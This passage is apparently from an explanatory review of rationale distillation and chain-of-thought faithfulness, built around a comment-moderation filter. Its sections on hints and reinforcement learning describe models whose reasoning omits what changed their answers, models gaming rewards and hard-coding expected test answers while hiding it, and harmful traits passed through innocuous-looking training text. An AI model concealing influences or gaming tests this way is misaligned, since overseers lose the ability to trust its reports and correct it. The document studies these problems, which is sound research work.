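so a prediction of 10 months for an actual sentence of 12 scores 0.61. For a student with 7 billion parameters, imitation raised the share of responses that contained all four steps from 44% to 92%, and the average sentence score from 0.211 to 0.422. Reinforcement learning raised them further, to 97% and 0.551. Imitation therefore gave the student most of the format, but much of its skill at sentencing came later, from rewards that the teacher's text played no part in. A rationale from the finished student is no longer simply a copy of the teacher's style of reasoning.

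### Where rationales help

Rationales can also make a student worse. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, once with answers alone and once with GPT-3.5's rationales placed before the answers. The rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks. They raised it by more than 40% on all four sets of mathematics problems and also helped on two sets of science questions. The other tasks included sentiment analysis and recognising paraphrases, which a reader can often do without working through any steps. Screening comments for abuse is probably more like those tasks than like arithmetic, so rationales may not improve the engineer's filter.

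The gains tended to be larger on tasks where the student did badly when trained on answers alone, and on tasks where LLaMA-2's rationales were long. The length of GPT-3.5's rationales showed no such pattern. When Zhu and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with other students and prompts and with stronger teachers, rationales still lowered performance on some tasks.

They also measured what they call reliability, by which they mean calibration: whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. They had each student answer every question ten times and took the share of runs that agreed on the most common answer as its confidence. They then sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

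ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Suppose the filter labels 60 comments with an average confidence of 0.9 and gets 75% of them right, and labels 40 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60% right. Its error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09.

On 12 of the 18 tasks, students trained on rationales had a lower calibration error than students trained on answers alone. On the five tasks with the largest improvement, the average error was 0.506 without rationales and 0.059 with them. This is probably because a student that answers directly repeats the same wrong answer in all ten runs, whereas one that writes a rationale can write a different one each time, so the variation in its answers shows how uncertain it is.

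Changes in calibration closely followed changes in accuracy:

improvement in ECE = 0.748 · (change in accuracy) + 0.046

By this formula, rationales improve calibration unless they lower accuracy by more than about 6 percentage points. Better calibration helps someone decide how far to trust an answer, but a well-calibrated student can still write reasons unrelated to its answers.

### Correct and incorrect reasoning traces

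If a student model learns to reason the way its training text does, training it on false reasoning should harm its performance. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested this with two small students, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B. They needed reasoning traces that a program could check, so they used rules to build them from questions that come with a text containing the answer. Each trace gives the type of question, followed by the quoted facts needed to answer it.

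One question is where Morus Hasratyan worked while employed at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The correct trace gives the relation as "during" and quotes the fact that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace gives another relation and quotes an irrelevant fact. Either way, the training example ends with the correct answer, the museum. After training on incorrect traces, Llama quoted a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959 and then answered with the museum.

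The questions came from three datasets. CoTemp QA has questions about events that overlap in time, Microsoft's MARCO contains real search queries with long passages, and Facebook's bAbI consists of simple reasoning exercises. The table gives the share of correct answers on MARCO and bAbI.

| Training data | MARCO, Qwen | MARCO, Llama | bAbI, Qwen | bAbI, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.7% | 0% | 12.8% |
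| Answers only | 3.4% | 33.4% | 97.9% | 96.5% |
| Correct traces and answers | 26.3% | 33.7% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Incorrect traces and answers | 20.3% | 28.9% | 95.2% | 86.2% |

For Qwen on MARCO, incorrect traces produced about three quarters of the gain that correct ones did. On CoTemp, both students did best after training on incorrect traces, better than after training on answers alone. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that incorrect traces do not necessarily lower accuracy. Their results support this, but students did 5 to 8 points better with correct traces in three of the four comparisons in the table.

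The MARCO and bAbI results are weaker evidence than they seem. On MARCO, students trained on incorrect traces quoted the relevant passage more often than those trained on correct ones (52.5% against 40.6% for Qwen, and 43.9% against 21.4% for Llama). Their own traces were therefore often at least partly right, which could explain some of their success. On bAbI, students trained on incorrect traces never included the right facts in their own, but students trained on answers alone did best, so the task didn't require traces. CoTemp is the strongest evidence because training on incorrect traces led to worse reasoning but better answers.

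Something other than the reasoning in the traces may have helped the students. An incorrect trace still quotes a sentence from the right text in the right format, and it gives the student more tokens to compute over before answering. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

#### What the 28% measures

According to the abstract, correct traces led to correct solutions "only for 28% test-set problems". This is the share of all test problems on which the student got both the trace and the answer right, not the success rate after a correct trace. It appears to be Qwen's result on CoTemp after training on correct traces, since the published breakdown gives shares between 1% and 23% for Llama on CoTemp and for both students on the other datasets. When Qwen wrote a correct trace on CoTemp, its answer was right 57% of the time.

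A low joint share may just mean that students seldom write a fully correct trace. Testing whether correct traces tend to accompany correct answers requires comparing answer accuracy after correct traces with accuracy after incorrect ones. The published error rates allow this comparison for Llama after training on correct traces.

| Dataset | Share of traces fully correct | Right answer after a correct trace | Right answer after an incorrect trace |
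|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | 38% | 48% | 41% |
| MARCO | 19% | 5% | 40% |
| bAbI | 24% | 94% | 94% |

On bAbI, the answer is just as likely to be right whether or not the trace is correct. A correct trace makes a right answer slightly more likely on CoTemp but less likely on MARCO, perhaps because the MARCO questions whose passages are easiest to find have long answers that rarely match the reference wording. These comparisons don't show what would happen if someone changed the trace and let the same student continue from it, which would test the student's own rationales.

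### The most useful traces were rated the hardest to follow

For the news site, a rationale that trains the filter well would ideally also be one that a commenter can read. Bhambri and colleagues tested whether the two go together by training two larger students, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four kinds of trace for CoTemp:

- R1's own traces, kept only where R1 answered correctly.
- Summaries of those traces in under 100 words, written by GPT-4o-mini.
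- Explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards, given the question, the trace and the answer.
- The short rule-based traces.

The students trained on R1's own traces gave the most accurate answers.

The team then recruited 100 people on Prolific and divided them into four groups of 25, each of which saw only one kind of trace. For five questions, participants read the facts, the question, the model's answer and the trace. They then rated, from 1 to 5, statements about whether the trace was predictable, comprehensible and faithful, and about how much mental work it took to follow. R1's traces were rated the least interpretable, with an average of 3.39, and averaged 4.59 for cognitive load, where a higher number means more effort. The rule-based traces were rated the most interpretable. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), which appears to report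 the same study, places the summaries and the later explanations in between.

The difference in effort is easy to believe, since for one question about a politician, the trace in R1's style runs to several hundred words and weighs one position against another, while the rule-based trace is two sentences long. R1's traces still averaged 3.39, above the midpoint of the scale, so participants found them tiring but not opaque. The ratings measure how plausible the traces were, not how faithful. The study shows that, at least for this one kind of question, the text that trains a student best may not be the text that people most like to read.

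The traces in the study also show how literally a student can copy its training text. One student, trained on explanations written after the answers, began, "Okay, the user wants me to explain my reasoning", and went on to say that the user seemed satisfied with the initial answer, though it had not yet given one. That remark was appropriate in the training text because GPT-4o-mini was explaining an existing answer. A student trained on "I blocked this because of the insult" could likewise learn to write that sentence whether or not the insult affected its decision.

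### How the teacher's text comes about

Like Yang and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues kept a rationale only if it led to the correct answer, and they queried GPT-3.5 up to ten times per question to get one. If GPT-3.5 answers a certain kind of question correctly only 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The training set would then contain a rationale with the right answer for nearly nine in ten of these questions, and someone who read only the training set would badly overestimate how often GPT-3.5 answers them correctly.

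Another common method is to give the teacher the correct answer and have it write a rationale that leads there. The rationale then explains why the answer might be right, but it can't record how the teacher found the answer, because the teacher was given it. Kang and colleagues generated their legal rationales this way. In early experiments, the teacher's explanations worked backwards from the known judgment, so the researchers wrote a stricter prompt that required the teacher to work forwards from the facts to the law, the charge and finally the sentence.

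To measure the difference, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter student on both kinds of rationale and kept everything else fixed. They also had colleagues with legal training edit one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the severity of an injury or the quantity of a drug, and checked whether the student's article, charge or sentence changed in the direction the law requires. Their "counterfactual consistency rate" is the share of cases in which it did.

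| Teacher's rationale | Sentence score after imitation | Sentence score after reinforcement learning | Counterfactual consistency after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | 0.404 | 0.522 | 0.60 |
| Forward | 0.422 | 0.551 | 0.83 |

The gain of 0.029 in the final sentence score is small, but about as large as the gain from using a much better teacher. When Kang and colleagues kept the forward prompt and replaced a 7-billion-parameter teacher with Claude Opus 4.8, the final score rose from 0.532 to 0.558. Forward rationales had a much larger effect on consistency. Students trained on them responded correctly to a changed fact in 23 more cases per hundred.

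Kang and colleagues' result shows that the order of the training text can make a student more sensitive to the facts that should matter. They also take the student's consistency as evidence that its reasoning drives its predictions, but the test cannot establish this. The lawyers changed the facts of the case and left the student to write a new rationale, so a student that predicted the sentence directly from the facts and then wrote matching reasons would also pass.

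The stricter prompt doesn't make the rationales a record of the teacher's reasoning, because it still supplied the judgment. When the teacher writes that a defendant's surrender justifies a lighter sentence, its prompt has already included the light sentence. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the rationales may be post-hoc and describe them as weak supervision with no authority as legal explanations.

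### Influences that the teacher leaves out

Developers could avoid both problems by letting a teacher reason without the answer and keeping everything it writes, but the text might still omit what decided the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. They asked each model multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it or a line of metadata that contained it. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint.

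Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to brevity. In a separate experiment, the team trained models by reinforcement learning in environments where a planted flaw let them earn rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of their chains of thought.

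Both models date from early 2025, and the exact rates may not hold for their successors. The hints were also easy to use without writing out any reasoning. A model that needs its chain of thought to solve a problem has less opportunity to leave out the steps that matter. But labelling a comment as abusive takes little reasoning, so a model could easily fail to mention something that influenced its label.

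The omission matters for distillation because R1's traces are widely used as training data. Suppose each comment the engineer sends to the large model still carries a tag showing how many users reported it. The tag influences the large model's labels, but the model's rationales mention only insults. The filter then trains on these rationales and on labels that depend partly on the tag. If the filter also sees the tag, it can learn to rely on it while writing about insults. Otherwise, it has to find something else in the comments that predicts the labels. Checking every rationale for errors would not reveal the problem, since each might correctly describe a real insult.

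### Traits that the text does not mention

In the report tag case, an engineer could in principle find the omitted cause by examining the inputs. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can also pick up a trait from text that has no visible connection with it. Their teachers were no larger than their students, because each teacher was a copy of the student's base model with a trait added by a prompt or by fine-tuning.

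In one experiment, researchers prompted GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything but numbers in the right format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before fine-tuning on the numbers and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

The effect also occurred with rationales. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and then had it write chains of thought for school mathematics problems. They removed the chains that reached wrong answers and used another language model to screen out any that showed signs of the trait. A student trained on the remaining text, which read as correct solutions to the problems, still gave harmful answers to some unrelated questions.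 Students trained on the reasoning of ordinary models almost never did.

The transfer depends on the teacher and the student sharing a base model. Training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano passed a trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but not to Qwen2.5-7B. Transfer between different OpenAI models also generally failed, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Cloud and colleagues explain this exception by the two models' shared initial parameters. The trait therefore doesn't seem to be a hidden meaning in the numbers that any model could interpret. Showing the numbers to a model in its prompt, without training on them, did not transfer the trait either.

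A short calculation explains why the shared start matters. Let θ be the parameters that both models start from. A small training step d gives the teacher its trait, so its parameters become θ + d. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about A · d, where A is the matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the parameters. If the student takes a gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

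s = η · Aᵀ · A · d

The overlap between this step and the teacher's is

s · d = η · ‖A · d‖² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore can't point away from the teacher's, whatever the input is about. Unless A · d is zero, it points partly in the same direction, and so towards the trait. If the two models start from different parameters, the difference between their outputs no longer has the form A · d, and the guarantee no longer holds. Cloud and colleagues' proof covers a single small step, while their experiments use many, so the proof explains why transfer is possible but doesn't predict how strong it will be.

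A large teacher and a small student normally have different initial parameters, so this route is unlikely to affect a filter distilled from a much larger model. It does apply when a developer fine-tunes a model on rationales written by another copy of the same model, as many do to improve it. The copy's other traits could then pass to the model even if someone read every rationale and found nothing wrong.

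## Whether a small model's rationale accounts for its own answer

Suppose the filter now writes a rationale before it labels each comment. It writes "The comment insults another reader" and blocks the comment. A moderator would probably take the sentence as the reason for the decision. That assumes both that the sentence influenced the label, so that a different sentence could have led to a different label, and that it describes what the label depended on.

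Either assumption can be true without the other. In all four cases below, the moderator sees the same sentence and the same label.

| What happens inside the filter | Does the rationale influence the label? | Does it describe the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| The filter notices an insult, writes about it, and bases the label on what it wrote | Yes | Yes |
| A tag showing many user reports leads the filter to write about an insult, and it bases the label on what it wrote | Yes | No |
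| An insult settles the label before the filter writes anything | No | Yes |
| The word "you" settles the label before the filter writes anything | No | No |

An engineer can test whether a rationale influences the filter's decision by editing the rationale and letting the filter continue from the edited text. To test whether the rationale describes the decision accurately, she has to edit the comment the filter reads. If the rationale cites an insult and the filter still blocks the comment after she removes it, the rationale left something out. A commenter who wants to know what to change needs an accurate description, even if the rationale had no effect on the decision. Influence matters more to an engineer who hopes to correct the filter's decisions by correcting its rationales.

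### Predicting the label from the rationale

Most papers on distilled rationales make neither edit and measure simulatability instead. A second language model, the simulator, predicts the filter's label from the comment alone and then from the comment and the rationale together. The rationale's contribution is the difference:

gain = Acc(comment and rationale) − Acc(comment)

Acc is the share of the filter's labels, right or wrong, that the simulator predicts correctly. A filter can still raise this score by revealing its label in the rationale. If the simulator predicts 70% of the labels from the comments alone, rationales that only state the label can raise Acc by the maximum of 30 points.

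Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a correction in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, usually shortened to LAS. The simulator also predicts the label from the rationale alone. If it succeeds, the rationale counts as leaking the label. LAS averages the gains of the leaking and non-leaking groups, with equal weight whatever their sizes:

LAS = ½ · (gain on leaking items + gain on non-leaking items)

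Suppose the simulator gives these results on 100 comments:

| Rationales | Comments | Right from the comment | Right with the rationale added | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 56 | 80 | +30 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 14 | 10 | −20 points |
| All | 100 | 70 | 90 | +20 points |

The simple gain is 20 points, but LAS is (30 − 20) / 2, or 5 points. The whole gain comes from the rationales that revealed the label, and the others made the simulator less accurate.

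The correction for leakage is rough. With two labels, a simulator that guesses from an uninformative rationale will be right about half the time, so some rationales count as leaking by chance. A good rationale can also leak. For example, "it calls another reader an idiot" reveals the label by giving a real reason for it. If every rationale leaks, there is no non-leaking group to include in the average.

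Papers on distillation often report the simple gain in the simulator's accuracy and call it LAS, so their scores include any gain from rationales that stated the answer.

### Why training on separate tasks scores near zero

Dai, Li and colleagues used the simple gain to compare several ways of training students in *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation* (2024). Their teacher, GPT-3.5, wrote rationales for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 difficult reasoning tasks. The students were copies of LLaMA2-7B, and the simulators were ChatGPT and GPT-4. The table gives the gain in percentage points.

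| Model | ChatGPT as simulator | GPT-4 as simulator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 41.1 | 36.3 | 38.7 |
| Student: rationale, then answer | 40.8 | 29.8 | 35.3 |
| Student: CasCoD, the paper's own method | 40.8 | 31.6 | 36.2 |
| Student: rationale, then answer, plus answers alone | 36.2 | 25.8 | 31.0 |
| Student: separate tasks | 6.6 | −0.1 | 3.25 |

The last row is Hsieh and colleagues' format, in which the model produces the label and the rationale in separate runs. Neither run receives the other's output, so the two can disagree. On a borderline comment, the label might be "acceptable" while the rationale describes an insult. A simulator that relies on the rationale then predicts the wrong label, and these errors can cancel most of the gain from cases where the two agree.

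When the student writes the rationale first, its answer continues the same text, so a simulator reading that text will often reach the same answer. This readily explains a score of 35, but a student that chose its answer first and then wrote a matching argument could score just as well. Dai and colleagues split each of the teacher's outputs at the words "Therefore, the answer is", but the sentence before those words may already contain the answer, and the simple gain doesn't correct for this.

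CasCoD trains the student to write the rationale from the question, and to give the answer from the question and the rationale:

L = (1 − α) · L(rationale | question) + α · L(answer | question, rationale)

These are the two parts of the ordinary rationale-then-answer loss, with an adjustable weight α. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are close, although their version with two separate passes did better than a single-pass version. CasCoD raised the simulatability gain by only 0.9 points, with GPT-4 as the simulator. It raised accuracy more, from 54.2% to 59.4% on BIG-Bench Hard and from 59.6% to 70.6% on easy science questions that were not part of the training tasks.

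Dai and colleagues developed CasCoD because they suspected that student models form a "preset answer" as soon as they read the question. To test this, they prompted each student to answer immediately and compared that answer with the one it gave after a rationale. On one collection of unfamiliar tasks, when the immediate answer was wrong, the answer after the rationale was also wrong 79.7% of the time for the ordinary student and 73.3% for the CasCoD student. When the immediate answer was right, the answer after the rationale was also right 47.5% of the time for the ordinary student and 57.4% for the CasCoD student.

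Dai and colleagues conclude that CasCoD weakens the harmful effect of wrong preset answers. But any student whose answers after a rationale became more accurate would probably show both changes, whatever the reason. Writing a rationale does seem to affect the answer, since the ordinary student abandoned a right immediate answer more than half the time, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

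### When "faithfulness" means that the text supports the answer

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also reports the faithfulness of students trained on BIG-Bench Hard. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 the question, the rationale and the student's answer, and had them judge whether the rationale supported the answer. The ordinary rationale-then-answer student scores 74.2%. This is about twice its score in the earlier paper, but the two scores are not comparable because the papers measured faithfulness differently.

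By this measure, CasCoD scored 77.4%, the teacher scored 86.8%, and the paper's own method, CoPeD, scored 81.2%. CoPeD trains a student to answer from correct rationales and to rewrite incorrect ones. It also gives more weight to examples whose rationale and answer both fit what the student has learned. Accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard was 69.8% with CoPeD and 60.2% with CasCoD.

Like the annotators in *Disagreeing Rationales*, the judges saw only finished text, so their verdicts are closer to a measure of plausibility. A filter could get a perfect score by blocking comments that contain "you" and then inventing a convincing insult to explain each block.

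Xie and colleagues also report "soundness", the share of rationales that support the correct answer. CoPeD scored 70.2%. At least 11% of its rationales therefore supported the student's answer but not the correct one. A moderator who judged the filter by how well its reasons fitted its labels would accept these cases, even though the labels were wrong.

### Answers before and after the rationale

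Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, tested for influence by tracking the answer as the rationale grew. They divided each model's rationale into steps and had the model answer after every step:

cᵢ = P(final answer | question, first i steps)

If c is high from the start and stays high, the model had probably determined its answer before writing the rationale. If c rises over the course of the rationale, the rationale probably helped the model reach the answer.

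The study used nine sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on common sense and other subjects where earlier research had found that rationales help little. It covered three distilled models, which had learned from DeepSeek R1's reasoning traces, three ordinary instruction-tuned models, and two reasoning models that had learned to write long traces through reinforcement learning. The distilled models' final answer differed from their immediate answer in 65% of cases on average, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reasoning models. The distilled models' confidence often rose sharply at the end of the rationale, while the instruction-tuned models' confidence was mostly flat.

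Part of the difference comes from how badly some distilled models answer without a rationale. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, the 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model was right 19% of the time when it had to answer immediately, which is about chance, and 86% of the time after writing a rationale. An instruction-tuned Qwen of the same size scored 87% immediately and 86% after a rationale. An immediate answer that is a random guess will differ from the final answer 80% of the time.

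The distilled models learned from examples that put a trace before the answer, so they may do worse when made to answer immediately simply because that format is unfamiliar. Even so, a model that scores 19% without its rationale and 86% with it needs to write something before it answers well. The comparison doesn't show that the model needs the particular reasons it writes. Some of the student models trained by Bhambri and colleagues answered better after training on incorrect traces, which is a reason not to assume that it does.

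#### Where influence and description separate

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested whether a model's rationale acknowledges a hint that changed its answer. They used two of Chen and colleagues' hints, the professor's opinion and the metadata, on questions from CommonsenseQA and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For four models, the table gives the share of switches to the hinted answer in which the rationale acknowledged the hint as a reason, adjusted for switches that would have happened by chance.

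| Model | CommonsenseQA, metadata | CommonsenseQA, professor | GPQA, metadata | GPQA, professor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-32B, distilled from R1 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Qwen-7B, distilled from R1 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

The 7-billion-parameter distilled model almost never acknowledged the metadata. Yet when it followed a hint on CommonsenseQA without acknowledging the hint, its confidence in the suggested answer rose as it wrote. The rationale seems to have led the model to the answer but left out why it went in that direction. Similarly, the filter's report tag leads it to write about an insult.

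QwQ-32B showed the opposite pattern on GPQA. When its rationale acknowledged the hint, its confidence in the suggested answer was high before the first reasoning step and changed little afterwards. The rationale described the cause of the answer but seems to have had little influence on it. This is weaker evidence than editing the rationale would provide, because a different rationale might still have changed the answer.

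These results are a problem for any test that measures faithfulness by how much a model's answer depends on its rationale. The small distilled model would score well on such a test, but someone reading its rationales would rarely learn that the metadata had affected its answers.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, offer a test that doesn't require a new hint for every possible influence. They consider how information travels from the prompt P, through the chain of thought C, to the answer A. In a faithful model, it should travel through the chain of thought, with no shortcut from the prompt to the answer. This leads to three criteria:

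- **Sufficiency:** the chain of thought settles the answer, so the remaining uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
- **Completeness:** once the chain of thought is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- **Necessity:** changing the chain of thought changes the answer.

H is entropy, which is 0 bits when the answer is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. I is the amount by which knowing the prompt reduces that entropy. Suppose the filter writes "it insults another reader" about 200 comments, half of which have a report tag. It blocks 90 of the tagged comments and 50 of the others. Given only the rationale, the chance of a block is 70%, so the entropy is 0.88 bits. Knowing about the tag as well reduces this to an average of 0.73 bits. The tag therefore adds 0.15 bits of information that the rationale lacks, so the rationale is incomplete.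 It also isn't very sufficient, since 0.88 bits is close to the 1 bit of a coin toss.

Jia and colleagues require all three criteria because a model can meet some and fail others. A filter that picks the label first and then writes a matching reason can pass the sufficiency test but not the necessity test. A filter that uses both its rationale and the tag can pass the necessity test but not the completeness test. A filter that blocks everything passes the completeness test trivially, because its label is always the same and nothing in the prompt could help anyone predict it.

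To estimate sufficiency, they have a separate model predict the answer from the chain of thought and measure its uncertainty. For the other two criteria, they prefer gradients, which also helped Zhong and colleagues' investigators. They add up the gradients separately for the prompt and the chain of thought. If a large share of the total comes from the chain of thought, this suggests that the model uses it, whereas a large share from the prompt suggests a shortcut. They also tried blocking the answer's access to either part and measuring how much the model's probabilities changed.

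Jia and colleagues checked these measures on two models that had changed their answers to follow a hint. Four language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought 89.4% of the time, and that a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 did so 54.3% of the time. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. The blocking measure of necessity ranked the distilled model higher, and they conclude that this measure is unreliable on its own.

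Comparing two models is a weak test, since a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking them correctly. The blocking measure may also have been right about necessity, meaning how much a model's answer depends on its rationale. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' distilled models depended heavily on their rationales but did not always acknowledge what had shaped their answers, and the distilled model here may be another example. Acknowledging a hint is evidence that a rationale describes what shaped the answer, not that the answer depends on the rationale, so there is no reason to expect acknowledgment and necessity to rank models in the same order.

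A rationale can also meet all three criteria while omitting the cause of the answer. Suppose the tag always leads the filter to write about an insult, and the filter always blocks a comment after writing about one. The rationale determines the label, the tag adds no information about the label once the rationale is known, and a different rationale would produce a different label. But someone who reads the rationale learns nothing about the tag. Completeness requires the text to contain all the information that predicts the answer, but not to state where that information came from.

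### Training a student to follow its rationale

#### SCOTT

*SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) aimed to train student models that base their answers on their rationales, and started with the teacher's rationales. Of 100 GPT-3 rationales examined, 42% added no information to the question and 37% did not justify the answer. A student trained on such rationales could learn to give answers that need not follow from its own rationales.

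Their remedy is contrastive decoding, which favours words that are more likely given the correct answer a* than given a wrong answer a′:

score(t) = log P(t | q, a*) + log [P(t | q, a*) / P(t | q, a′)]

Here q is the question, t is a possible next token, and both probabilities also depend on the text so far. One question asks whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. Suppose the teacher gives "fruit" a probability of 0.3 whichever answer it receives, but gives "spine" 0.2 with the correct answer and 0.05 with the wrong one. "Fruit" scores −1.20 and "spine" scores −0.22, so the teacher writes "spine". In the published example, ordinary decoding produced the remark that the back is not a fruit, while contrastive decoding produced an argument about the spine supporting the body. Human raters found that the rationale supported the answer 48% of the time with ordinary decoding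 and 63% with contrastive decoding.

The student then trains on counterfactual examples as well as ordinary ones. The teacher, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, writes a rationale for a wrong answer, and the student learns to give that answer after that rationale. For the filter, one training example might pair an insulting comment with a rationale that identifies an insult and the label "abusive", and another might pair the same comment with a rationale that calls it a joke between friends and the label "acceptable". The comment alone no longer determines the label, so training pushes the filter to use the rationale.

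Wang and colleagues tested whether a student's rationale affected its answer by randomly replacing half the rationale's tokens before the student answered. A student trained on human-written rationales lost as little as 1.1 percentage points of accuracy on CommonsenseQA, so its answers depended little on its rationales. Students trained with contrastive decoding lost more accuracy, and counterfactual training made the drop larger still. These students also improved more when the researchers substituted better rationales. Their accuracy on the ordinary test was about the same as that of students trained in other ways. Larger students were more accurate but had a lower simulatability gain, apparently because they were better at answering without their rationales.

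One weakness is that each example has a keyword marking it as ordinary or counterfactual. The student could learn to follow its rationale after the counterfactual keyword and ignore it after the ordinary one, which is the keyword given when the model is in use. The results with edited rationales suggest that the student doesn't keep the two behaviors entirely separate.

The benefit may also depend on the setting. Dai and colleagues applied SCOTT to BIG-Bench Hard with a different teacher and student, and it scored below ordinary training on both measures. Its simulatability gain was slightly lower, at 32.8 points compared with 35.3, and its accuracy was 42.4% compared with 54.2%.

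SCOTT trains the filter to base its label on its rationale but doesn't test what caused the filter to write that rationale. If the report tag leads the filter to write about an insult, counterfactual training could make the label depend more on that sentence while the rationale still doesn't mention the tag.

#### Restricting what the model learns from

Jia and colleagues also tried to strengthen the path through the chain of thought, in their case during reinforcement learning. In their most consistent method, only the chain-of-thought positions directly change the model's parameters, so training can't directly reinforce a shortcut at the prompt or answer positions.

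Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with a new method on mathematics problems without hints, then tested it on problems with wrong hints. It followed the hints about as often as a model trained in the usual way. Among the answers that followed a hint, the share whose chain of thought contained the hinted value reached about 90%, whereas under the usual training this share fell over time. This measure overstates openness, because a model can present the hinted value as its own result. The share that explicitly acknowledged the hint stayed stable under the new method and fell under the usual one.

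In another experiment, models with 4 billion parameters learned to repair faulty code and earned rewards for passing visible tests. They learned to pass nearly all of these, often by writing a table of the expected answers, but passed only about 32% of hidden tests. After the usual training, the models almost never revealed this trick in their chains of thought. After training with the new method, they revealed it much more often but continued to use it.

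### Training a model to disclose what influenced it

A model can be trained directly to give rationales that describe its own behavior. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a rationale if it helps a simulator predict what the model would do on a changed input.

Suppose the engineer adds the remark "I think this comment is abusive" to a prompt, and the filter changes its label from "acceptable" to "abusive". The simulator reads the prompt with the remark, the filter's rationale and the filter's label, then predicts the label without the remark. If the rationale mentions only an insult, the simulator will probably predict "abusive" and be wrong. If the rationale is that the filter would have allowed the comment but is deferring to the user, the simulator can correctly predict "acceptable". The filter earns no reward for attributing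 its label to the remark when the remark made no difference, because that would also mislead the simulator.

When a model's rationale fails this test, the model has up to ten attempts to rewrite it to state the influence. Training then makes the successful rationales more likely and the failed ones less likely. Hase and Potts found that rewriting was about five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone and didn't make the rationales longer.

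They report results as the geometric mean of two rates:

G = √(recall × (1 − false-alarm rate))

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects. Suppose a remark changes 100 labels out of 1,000. A simulator that never reports influence is right 90% of the time, but its recall and G are both zero. A simulator that detects 80 of the 100 and raises false alarms on 45 of the other 900 has a G of √(0.80 × 0.95), or 0.87.

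Training raised G by 31 to 48 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on four datasets covering logic, ethics and law. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The simulator did no better than before when it saw the answers without the rationales, so the improvement came from the rationales. In one example, a user describes eating her husband's last donut and adds that she thinks it was acceptable. After training, the model's output begins with an argument that eating it was wrong, followed by the sentence "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective".

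Prompting for faithful reasoning was much less effective. With Qwen3-235B, the best of several prompts, one of which described the test, scored 25 points below the trained model.

Hase and Potts tested models of different sizes, though not students trained on a teacher's rationales. On kinds of remark absent from training, G rose from 35% to 61% for Qwen3-4B and from 35% to 70% for Qwen3-235B. A small filter might therefore benefit too, though perhaps less than a large model.

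The improvement was mostly limited to influences like those in training. When the added remarks argued against an answer instead of for one, G rose only from 53% to 57%. Hase and Potts also had a language model write broader counterfactuals, for example by replacing "most" with "least" in a question. Training on these raised the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets the rise came from more predictable answers, not better rationales. Training on either added remarks or broader counterfactuals didn't help with the other.

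For the comment filter, this means someone has to suspect an influence before they can train the filter to include it in its rationales. An engineer who varies only users' remarks has little reason to expect the rationales to start showing that the filter responds to the word "you".

### Students that see only selected words

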